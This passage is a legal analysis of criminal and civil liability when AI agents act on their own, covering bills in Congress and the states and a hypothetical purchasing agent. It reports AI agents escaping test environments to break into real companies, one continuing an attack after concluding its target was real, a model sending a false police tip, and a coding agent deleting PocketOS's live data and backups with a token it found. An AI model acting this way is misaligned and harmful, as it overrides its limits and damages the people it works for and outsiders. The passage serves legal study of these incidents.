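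The closest precedent is probably the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself between computers. It spread far faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, reasoning that he had intended to enter the computers and that the Act did not require intent to cause damage. The case shows that a program's surprising behavior is not always an excuse. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI says it was trying to contain its models.

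### Whose intent counts as the company's

Federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company for an employee's crime. Under a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This holds even if the employee is junior and the company had forbidden the act. If an OpenAI engineer had stolen the test answers to improve a model's score, OpenAI might well have been guilty.

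Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". His comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it does little to support convicting OpenAI under current law, because replacing the agent with an employee adds the guilty mind that is missing from the prosecutors' case. Ohm seems to agree. He does not regard agents' actions as independent of their creators, but according to Zweifel-Keegan, he testified that the hacking laws are badly suited to cover those actions.

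Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who has litigated hacking cases, also rejects the comparison with employees. He thinks a victim probably could not prove that a language model "intended" to hack anyone, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews by TechCrunch.

Prosecutors therefore have difficulty attributing intent to the company, whether they treat the software as a tool or as something like an employee. If it is a tool, the company did the accessing, but a tool has no intentions to attribute to the company. If it is more like an employee, it might have intentions, but the law does not recognize software as an employee or a person. A model can pursue a goal through hundreds of steps without a court being able to attribute that goal to the company.

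Ohm's comparison also gives different results for different incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A human tester who believed that would not have known that the targets were real, and would have had a good defense. But in four test runs, all involving the same organization, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. A human who continued after realizing this would be in serious legal trouble. In another incident, a newer model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

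A prosecutor might instead try to prove the company's guilt by combining what several employees knew. In 1987, a federal appeals court let a jury combine the knowledge of a bank's employees in this way. If one engineer knows that a model has escaped from earlier tests, and another knows that the next test will use the same setup, the company may be treated as knowing that an escape is likely. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and even where they accept it, combined knowledge does not amount to an intention to break into anything.

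### Routes around the missing intent

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department could act against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He also thinks that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to consider whether to make an example of the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

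Prosecutors would have difficulty finding a suitable offense. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes reckless damage only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer, so recklessness about whether a model might get into another company's systems is not enough. Many states make it a crime to recklessly endanger people. Those laws could apply if a company knowingly ran a dangerous test and its agent disabled a hospital's equipment, but not if the agent only stole test answers.

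Deliberately avoiding learning a fact can also count as knowing it. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 2011, the defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that deleted its test logs so that nobody would find an intrusion might meet this test. Anthropic instead searched the records of 141,006 test runs for intrusions.

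**Innocent instruments.** A person who gets someone else to commit a crime unknowingly is guilty of that crime. If a man asks a hotel porter to fetch a suitcase he knows belongs to another guest, and the porter believes it is the man's, only the man is guilty of theft. Federal law punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person had done it directly. This rule should easily cover a criminal who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account, even if the agent chose the method.

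The doctrine makes a person who uses an instrument responsible for the instrument's act, but that person must personally have acted willfully. Prosecutors therefore cannot rely on the doctrine against a developer that wanted no intrusion.

**Negligence.** A few crimes require only carelessness. The Clean Water Act, for example, makes negligent pollution a federal crime. In 1999, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a railroad supervisor in Alaska after a worker on his project hit an oil pipeline with a backhoe. The supervisor did not intend the spill and was not at the site when it happened.

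Federal law has no crime of negligently letting software break into a computer. If an intrusion killed someone, a state could consider a charge of negligent homicide, which Rafaela Vasquez first faced over the Uber crash. Congress could create an offense of negligent containment, which would make the model's intentions largely irrelevant. But companies might respond by running fewer tests or looking less carefully for past intrusions.

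**Crimes after the intrusion.** Executives can also commit crimes in how they respond to an intrusion. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach that outside hackers had carried out. A similar case against an AI company would depend on what humans wrote and concealed, and prosecutors would not have to explain why a model did anything. But telling a victim late is not in itself obstruction. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian intrusions in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address. OpenAI has conceded that this was a poor response, but it is very different from hiding evidence from investigators.

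### The Act's civil claim

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue. They must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing systems. A company like Hugging Face could presumably reach that figure in a few days.

But a victim still has to prove that the defendant violated the Act, which includes proving intent. The victim needs to show only that intent was more likely than not, which helps when the evidence is mixed but doesn't help much if every available document suggests that the developer wanted its models to stay inside the test.

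California's ban on autonomy claims would not solve this problem either, because the plaintiff has to prove that the developer intended the intrusion, and the developer could still dispute that. The federal Act also bars civil claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A victim whose best evidence is that the developer tested carelessly should probably sue for ordinary negligence instead, although courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

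Hugging Face seems unlikely to test any of this in court. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has praised OpenAI's cooperation and said he does not want to sue. 凤凰网 reports that he still thinks the law should treat such incidents as illegal and hold companies responsible for their mistakes.

Someone else sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in September, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

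### Utah's criminal provision

Utah has a statute written for crimes involving AI. Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), section 76-2-107, allows a court to find a person guilty in two situations:

- The person commits an offense "with the aid of" generative AI.
- The person "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit the offense.

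Utah's law took effect on May 1, 2024. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) describes its purpose as closing a possible loophole. Without the law, a fraudster might have argued that he only typed a request and the chatbot committed the fraud. That argument would probably have failed anyway, because the rule on innocent instruments leads to the same result as the new law.

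| What happened | Does section 76-2-107 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A man has a chatbot write threats, which he sends to his neighbor | Yes, as an offense committed with the aid of AI |
| A woman tells an agent to steal a rival's customer list | Yes, as an intentional prompt |
| A trader tells an agent to make money "by any means", hoping it will steal | Probably, if prosecutors can prove what he hoped for |
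| A developer tells a model to attack a simulated company, and it attacks a real one | Probably not |
| A shop tells an agent to find the lowest price, and it breaks into a retailer's database | Probably not |

A defendant can most plausibly say that the AI acted on its own in the cases in the last two rows. The statute is weakest in these cases, so a new rule would be most useful for them.

A court would probably require intent both when someone "prompts" an AI to offend and when someone "otherwise causes" it to. A prosecutor might argue that "intentionally" applies only to "prompts", so that anyone who "otherwise causes" an AI to offend is guilty even if it was an accident. The grammar allows this reading, but the result would be extreme, since the shop owner in the last row could be guilty of a crime for asking for a bargain. Utah's criminal law also ordinarily requires at least recklessness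 unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and section 76-2-107 appears to assign responsibility for existing crimes rather than create a new one.

The section may also fail to cover some AI models because it borrows its definition of generative AI from Utah's consumer protection rule, which now covers only AI designed to converse with consumers. Utah's legislature probably wasn't thinking about hacking when it narrowed that definition. The definition includes commercial chatbots but may exclude a research prototype that its developer never planned to release, like one of the models in the Hugging Face attack.

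### What federal officials and former prosecutors say

FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier". He wanted to pursue people who create models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", and said the government should not punish those who lawfully build something that a criminal later alters.

The 2026 intrusions fit neither description. The models broke in during a test by their own developer, OpenAI, which had not built them to steal from Hugging Face, and no criminal had altered them. Patel's remarks suggest that such a case would be a low priority, though he did not expressly rule out an investigation.

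Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that." His statement leaves open whether a developer violates criminal law when nobody intended the break-in.

A White House executive order that cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally or to further other crimes. That description fits hackers with AI tools much better than a company whose test went wrong. The order can change prosecutors' priorities, but it cannot remove the Act's requirement that a person act "intentionally".

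Former Justice Department lawyers disagree about how far existing law reaches. Zweiback thinks a case based on reckless testing is possible. Kiran Raj, a former senior official who specializes in cybersecurity law, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the intrusions. He expects that even if an AI agent acts intentionally, prosecutors will struggle to attribute that intent to the company. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it now stands.

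Raj and Bailey seem to have the better argument about the Hugging Face attack, at least on the facts made public so far. Zweiback's view would be more persuasive if an intrusion endangered lives, because prosecutors could then charge offenses that do not require an intentional break-in.

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company over these intrusions. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, and *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that there were still no charges. Mills also reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators of AI agents.

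Governments have mostly relied on powers other than criminal law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, served its own subpoena (Baker, November 2, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The FTC is also investigating, and California's lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. These routes are attractive partly because some do not require proof that anyone intended a break-in.

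### The second incident

A company that knows its models have broken into someone's systems can't credibly claim to be surprised when it happens again. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises companies on AI and cybersecurity, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know one was possible. After several incidents, he thinks another intrusion is "at a minimum knowing".

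Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew it could. Nelson is not sure the comparison fits AI models. It works better for negligence than for hacking, because an owner who forgets to lock the cage has not intentionally attacked anyone.

The public learned about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face first, but several of the other intrusions happened earlier. Anthropic's began in April, Google's took place in May, and OpenAI's models entered the Australian websites in June. Anthropic and Google did not learn of theirs until late July. Incidents at four companies therefore do not show that the later ones ignored a warning from the first.

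OpenAI's position depends more on what its own staff knew before the Hugging Face attack. Hawley, who opened a Senate investigation in September, called it reckless that testing continued after the company had detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. If so, the attack may already have been a second incident.

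Every large developer has had notice of this risk since late July. *Excuses like 'AI did it' don't exist* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, who warned in July that AI agents used for security testing "can, and almost certainly will, go rogue". A company that now runs another hacking test without checking whether its models can reach the internet will find it hard to deny that it was careless. It may also have been reckless, because it knew of the risk and took it anyway.

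Knowing about a risk is still different from intending the result. Courts sometimes treat a result as intended if the defendant was practically certain it would happen, so a prosecutor might try to rely on how often intrusions occur. Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An intrusion was very unlikely in any single run, but a company that repeated the whole program unchanged could expect several more.

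A prosecutor would want to look at the whole program, and the company at the single run. The company's approach fits criminal law better. A construction firm that builds enough skyscrapers can expect a worker to die eventually, but this does not mean it intends to kill anyone. If the firm stops providing safety harnesses, it could face a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. Under current federal hacking law, an AI company that stops checking its test environments would face no equivalent charge for the break-in itself.

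## Bills in Congress and the states to widen or limit liability

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that an AI company could be guilty of hacking even if none of its employees meant to break in. Other legislators have drafted broader liability bills, and some want to protect AI companies or their customers from lawsuits instead.

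### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley announced the bill on September 29, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

But the fuller account by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a test for developers that is easier to meet than recklessness. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if two things were true:

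- It had not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.
- It knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

"Should have known" is the language of negligence, so on this account a developer could be guilty without having been aware of any risk.

A developer could no longer avoid liability by saying that no human intended the intrusion. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they were capable of it. It would have to argue that its safeguards were reasonable. Foreseeability would still matter to that argument, since a company could say that the model escaped through a flaw no competent engineer would have found.

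The test for users, whom 葉 calls operators, is less clear. In 葉's summary, operators are liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Software can't be reckless in law, so the recklessness is presumably the operator's. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent breaks into a retailer's database. If the bill requires knowledge, the shop can argue that nobody there knew it would. If it requires only recklessness, as Hawley's description suggests, the shop could lose if it had already caught the agent probing other companies' systems and left it running.

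The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute developers and operators, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Criminal liability is the most questionable part of the bill if "should have known" is enough for a conviction, because federal law rarely treats carelessness as a crime. Civil liability on the same terms is easier to defend because it would resemble ordinary negligence. A company like Hugging Face could sue under the Act without proving that anyone meant to attack it.

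The bill deals only with hacking, so it presumably would not apply when an AI system sends a false tip to the police. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had done this during testing.

### Paul Ohm's testimony

Hawley chaired the Senate hearing on September 30 at which Paul Ohm compared OpenAI's agents to employees. Ohm also said that civil courts could act without a new statute, using state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. He called the common law, which judges develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough to apply time-tested liability principles" to new situations. He was less optimistic about criminal law because of its intent requirements.

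Ohm still wanted Congress to adopt strict liability. Roll Call reports that the recommendation concerned AI developers in general. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes a narrower proposal that would cover developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury.

It is consistent to praise the common law and ask Congress to change it, because judges can hold a company responsible for its agent and still require the victim to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that burden, which can be very hard to meet when the evidence is inside the company and its own engineers can't explain what the model did.

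The narrower version would not help Hugging Face, since the attack is not known to have injured anyone. Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, which might help the company. The amendment would achieve little unless it also removed the intent requirement that already limits civil claims under the Act.

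### The CLAIM Act

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A third party here is someone outside the relationship between the developer and its customer, such as a cyclist knocked down by a customer's delivery robot. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

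Trahan's draft would therefore go much further than California's ban on autonomy claims. The makers of the household robot that injured an infant could not defeat a claim by showing that they had taken every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have foreseen the injury. The child's family would not need to find out why the robot injured the child.

A developer could presumably still deny that its system caused the harm. It might also argue that the agent's behavior was a superseding cause, because foreseeability usually limits strict liability too. Congress could rule out the second argument by making the developer liable for the agent's acts, as an employer is for an employee's. The headline of Trahan's press release refers to harms "caused by their agents", which fits that approach.

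Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." He is probably right about hacking prosecutions, but the warning seems too strong for civil lawsuits, because victims can already sue for negligence, though they may well lose.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act, with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin. They introduced it on September 29, 2025, as S. 2937, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim with four ways to hold a developer liable.

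| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | What remains of the autonomy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | Carelessness caused the harm, and usually that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Nobody could have foreseen the risk |
| Negligent failure to warn | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and poor warnings caused the harm | Nobody could have foreseen the risk |
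| Broken promise | The product did not match a specific statement about it, and this caused the harm | The AI's act broke the chain of causation |
| Dangerous defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, and the defect caused the harm | The AI's act broke the chain of causation |

The fourth route is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". It requires that the way people use the product be foreseeable, but not the AI's behavior.

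The bill also defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer can't argue that a behavior falls outside the design because nobody planned it. But the definition ties these behaviors to the "usual result" of the development process, and a developer might argue that a behavior seen once in a million conversations is not usual. A judge would have to decide how a behavior can be both unexpected and usual. The likely answer is that training a language model normally produces surprises, even if each one is rare.

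The negligent design route would make cases over unexplained accidents easier for plaintiffs, such as the family of the injured infant. A court could infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and the defect was not ruled out as a contributor.

Under the bill, deployers can partly rely on the argument that someone else was responsible. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise the court must release the deployer from the lawsuit if the developer is also a defendant and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and then try to recover the money from the developer. A hospital could thus shift liability to the maker of its diagnostic software, unless that would leave the patient with nobody to sue.

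The AI LEAD Act covers financial loss, unlike the EU's product liability directive, but it is poorly suited to the 2026 intrusions. It generally assesses defects at the time of "sale or distribution", but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI prototype. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business", but its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general and does not mention companies, so Hugging Face might have to ask an attorney general to sue.

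Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and device law, objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had decided liability. This is a fair criticism of the finding that a chatbot "exploited" teenagers who died, but a weaker objection to the bill's rules, since legislatures often act before courts have settled a question.

### Proposals in the states

New York's proposed Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act would make developers of large AI models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the models. The distinction makes some sense, because a user can read the warnings and decide whether to accept the risk, while a pedestrian hit by someone else's robot cannot. If the pedestrian sued, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful and the robot's behavior was unforeseeable. The family of a chatbot user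 who died would need a different legal basis for their claim.

State bills on misleading chatbots are much narrower. They reject the separate-entity argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. They would probably change few results, but a customer with a claim for a few hundred dollars would not have to argue the point.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, has written a model product liability bill for states. The bill would bar developers from defending themselves by saying that an AI model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intent. The bar on claims about intent could be useful when an agent's log contains a sentence like "I will hide this from the user", which a defense lawyer might present as evidence that the software, not the company, planned the deception. The bill would also void contracts that shift liability from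 the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) to other businesses.

The group's second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm and treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, much as courts already treat blasting. One of its findings is that no individual victim or deployer could absorb or insure against losses on that scale. The same may be true of developers, in which case even strict liability would give them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

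### Safe harbors and liability shields

Other proposals would let defendants avoid liability without claiming that the AI acted on its own. California's Senate Bill 813 of 2025 proposed a rebuttable presumption against liability for certified AI systems. A court would assume that the developer was not liable unless the plaintiff produced enough evidence to overcome that assumption.

The presumption would matter most when nobody can explain what the AI did. If the household robot had a certificate, the infant's family would have to show what the robot's makers had done wrong, even though nobody could find that out. Under the EU's directive, by contrast, a court presumes a defect when there is an obvious malfunction. A certificate is still a better reason to protect a company than the independence of its software, if the certifier tests for the kind of harm that occurred.

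In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal safe harbor for developers of AI tools that licensed professionals use. PYMNTS reports that a developer would qualify only if it published its key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model. If a radiologist relied on an AI tool and missed a tumor, the patient would have to seek compensation from the radiologist or the hospital, not the developer. This is reasonable if the radiologist can look at the scan and disagree with the tool. It would be much harder to justify for an agent that changes a patient's prescription before any doctor sees the change.

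Pearson (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes shielding end users from negligence liability because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This would turn the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm into a general rule for users. Most users can't inspect a model, but they can decide whether to give it their bank password. A shield that ignored this would protect the person best placed to prevent some accidents.

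If Lummis's safe harbor protected the developer and a broad user shield protected the radiologist, the patient might have nobody to sue, even though neither of them had claimed that the AI acted on its own.

A federal policy framework, apparently the White House's, also favors limits. According to The Fulcrum, it says that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The first limit would protect a company whose customer uses a chatbot to write threats. It would not obviously protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because no third party misused the models.

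### The antitrust exemption and the cost of liability

AI companies have lobbied for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Hawley attacked the request at the September hearing, complaining that executives admit their product is out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it." An antitrust exemption might let companies agree on safety measures or a slower pace of development, but it would not by itself stop an injured person from suing them.

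Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as quoted by Stanciuc. But he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

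A serious argument against wider liability is that it would slow useful development. Suppose a diagnostic tool catches a thousand cancers that doctors would have missed but causes ten wrong diagnoses that doctors would have avoided. Under strict liability, its developer might have to pay for all ten, while most of the benefit goes to patients and hospitals. If the developer can't raise its price enough, it may withdraw a tool that saves lives. Small companies would find lawsuits or insurance especially hard to afford. Several Republicans at the September hearing also worried about falling behind China.

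These are better arguments against strict liability than against a ban on autonomy claims. Under a negligence rule, a developer that tested its tool properly does not pay for the ten errors and can win without blaming the software. Strict liability does not always drive useful products off the market, since manufacturers have sold kettles and cars under it for decades. But a kettle maker can estimate how many kettles will fail, while the developer of a new kind of agent may have no comparable figures, so insurers might charge it a lot or refuse to cover it.

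Existing law also makes it hard for companies to plan. Eastland notes that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors present predictable rules as a benefit to developers.

### Status after the November elections

None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act went to a committee. Graham (2026) reported on October 1, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but LaCasse described it a day later as still planned. Trahan released her CLAIM Act only as a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

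The state proposals do not appear to have passed either. California's two-year session ended on November 30, so Senate Bill 813 would have to be reintroduced. Unfinished bills in New York lapse at the end of the year.

Congress could also override some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, supported by Trahan, that would block state laws on AI development for three years. It is debatable whether this would cover liability statutes, which may regulate development or only provide compensation after harm occurs. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft, would override certain state rules but let states provide greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm,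 so a defendant could still argue that its AI's behavior was unforeseeable.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, which should help Trahan and Murphy. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has rejected new AI safeguards but said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

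## Applying the rules to an AI agent that takes many steps

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data and the backups. The next morning, people came to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

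Four companies had some part in this, and each could have faced a claim.

| Company | What it contributed | Who might have sued it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read | Car rental firms, for breach of contract |
| Railway | Issued the token and carried out deletions immediately, without asking for confirmation | PocketOS, for breach of contract or negligence |
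| Cursor | Advertised guardrails against destructive commands | PocketOS, for misleading advertising |
| Anthropic | Supplied the model | PocketOS, for negligence |

Crane blamed Railway and Cursor and put off discussing the model's role. He had created the token to manage web addresses, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete data. Railway's response, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens with narrower access existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A jury could reasonably have assigned some fault to each company.

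Crane contacted lawyers, but it is unclear whether anyone sued. Railway recovered the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so there may have been little to sue over. The companies' contracts might also have capped what they owed each other.

Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". That claim helped him as a customer complaining about Cursor, but PocketOS could not have used it as a defense if a car rental firm had sued in California, because section 1714.46 applies to businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. Railway might have been able to argue this, since it had neither developed nor used the agent. But it would have gained little, because the complaint against Railway was that its system let anyone with the token delete everything.

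Markus Brinsa points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. This makes it hard to call the deletion a superseding cause, since the agent could do so much damage only because people had left it that access.

### An invented purchasing agent

PocketOS lost data through one command. An agent with a broader job can harm several people in different ways, and the law may treat each harm differently.

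Suppose a distributor of water filters tells a purchasing agent to restock and cut costs. The distributor bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. The agent then does three things that no human told it to do:

- It orders 40,000 filters at $5 each, although the warehouse needs 4,000.
- It emails the distributor's customers that a rival has recalled its filters, which is false. The rival loses $150,000.
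- It comes across a password and uses it to open a supplier's price database. The supplier spends $60,000 investigating the intrusion and securing its systems.

### The order for 40,000 filters

The seller of the filters expects $200,000, and the distributor wants to pay $20,000. If the distributor refuses the extra filters, the seller can sue for breach of contract.

The distributor might argue that no human agreed to buy 40,000 units. That argument will probably fail, because nearly every US state lets software form a contract that no individual reviewed. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite Connecticut's version of that rule and conclude that a company can't escape a contract by saying it didn't know what its AI agent was doing. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more doubtful that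 contract or agency law binds a business when its AI model malfunctions. Ayres and Balkin seem to have the better argument, because the distributor set up the agent to place orders.

The distributor would do better to argue mistake. If it had ordered 4,000 filters every quarter for years, the seller arguably had reason to know that something was wrong. But if the seller's own software accepted the order, a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, the question that divided the judges in *Quoine*.

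Even if the distributor loses, it may owe much less than $200,000. If it keeps the 4,000 filters it needs and the seller resells the other 36,000 for $4 each, the seller has lost $36,000 plus the cost of reselling them.

The distributor could try to recover that money from the vendor, perhaps because the vendor had promised that the agent would check orders against stock levels. The vendor could not credibly claim that unauthorized spending was unheard of, since ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator had misspent a user's money. The model's developer is probably not liable, because it promised the distributor nothing and Ramakrishnan finds no existing tort duty to prevent a model from making bad contracts.

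Section 1714.46 hardly matters to the seller's claim. If the distributor sued the vendor, the section would stop the vendor from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but the vendor could still point out that the distributor had set no spending limit.

### The false recall

The rival could sue the distributor for trade libel, which covers damaging falsehoods about a business's products. But the rival would have to prove that the distributor knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The distributor could answer that no human there knew about the emails. Section 1714.46 would not prevent this defense, because the distributor would be denying something the rival has to prove.

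The Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a business sue over false advertising about its products, is a better choice for the rival because it would not have to show that anyone knew the claim was false. The distributor could still dispute whether the emails reached enough customers to count as advertising, or whether they caused the loss. The distributor would probably lose if the agent had written to most of its customers.

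The vendor and the developer are harder to hold liable. They didn't advertise anything, so the rival would probably accuse them of negligence, and negligence law generally doesn't protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a 1931 New York case in which a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report but could not recover it from the accountants for ordinary negligence. He also imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving investment tips. Anyone who loses money by following them has no claim against the trader, however careless the trader was.

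*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that under product liability, the victim can sue any company that helped to supply the product. But product liability, too, typically requires an injury or damage to property.

The vendor and the developer could therefore win without mentioning the agent's independence. California's statute would matter only if a court first decided that they owed the rival a duty of care. They might then argue that the emails were extraordinary enough to break the chain of causation. The statute bars that argument only on its broad reading.

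### The price database

If a buyer at the distributor had knowingly used somebody else's password, the supplier could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act requires intent, so the distributor's best use of the autonomy claim in this example is to say that no human meant to enter the database.

Negligence law doesn't cover this situation either. Ramakrishnan describes almost the same case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it and the company spends heavily on protecting itself. He thinks tort law currently offers no remedy. In 2003, the California Supreme Court refused to treat unwanted emails to a company's employees as a trespass on its computers, because the emails had not damaged or impaired the system.

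The supplier could also sue for breach of contract, without having to prove intent, if the distributor had signed terms of use that prohibited unauthorized access. If the distributor's managers learned how the agent had obtained the prices and used them anyway, the distributor could no longer say that the software had acted alone, and the supplier might have a trade secret claim as well.

Without one of these, the supplier will probably absorb the $60,000. The vendor and the developer are even safer than the distributor, since they had no contract with the supplier and never saw the prices. Section 1714.46 doesn't change this, because the supplier would lose for lack of intent or lack of a duty.

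### Dividing the rival's loss

Suppose a court rules that all three companies owed the rival a duty of care, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the distributor, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the developer. The agent is assigned no fault because it is not a legal person. If the vendor is insolvent, either the other two companies or the rival must bear its $45,000 share.

| Company | Share of fault | Cost if all three can pay | Cost if the vendor is insolvent |
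|---|---|---|---|
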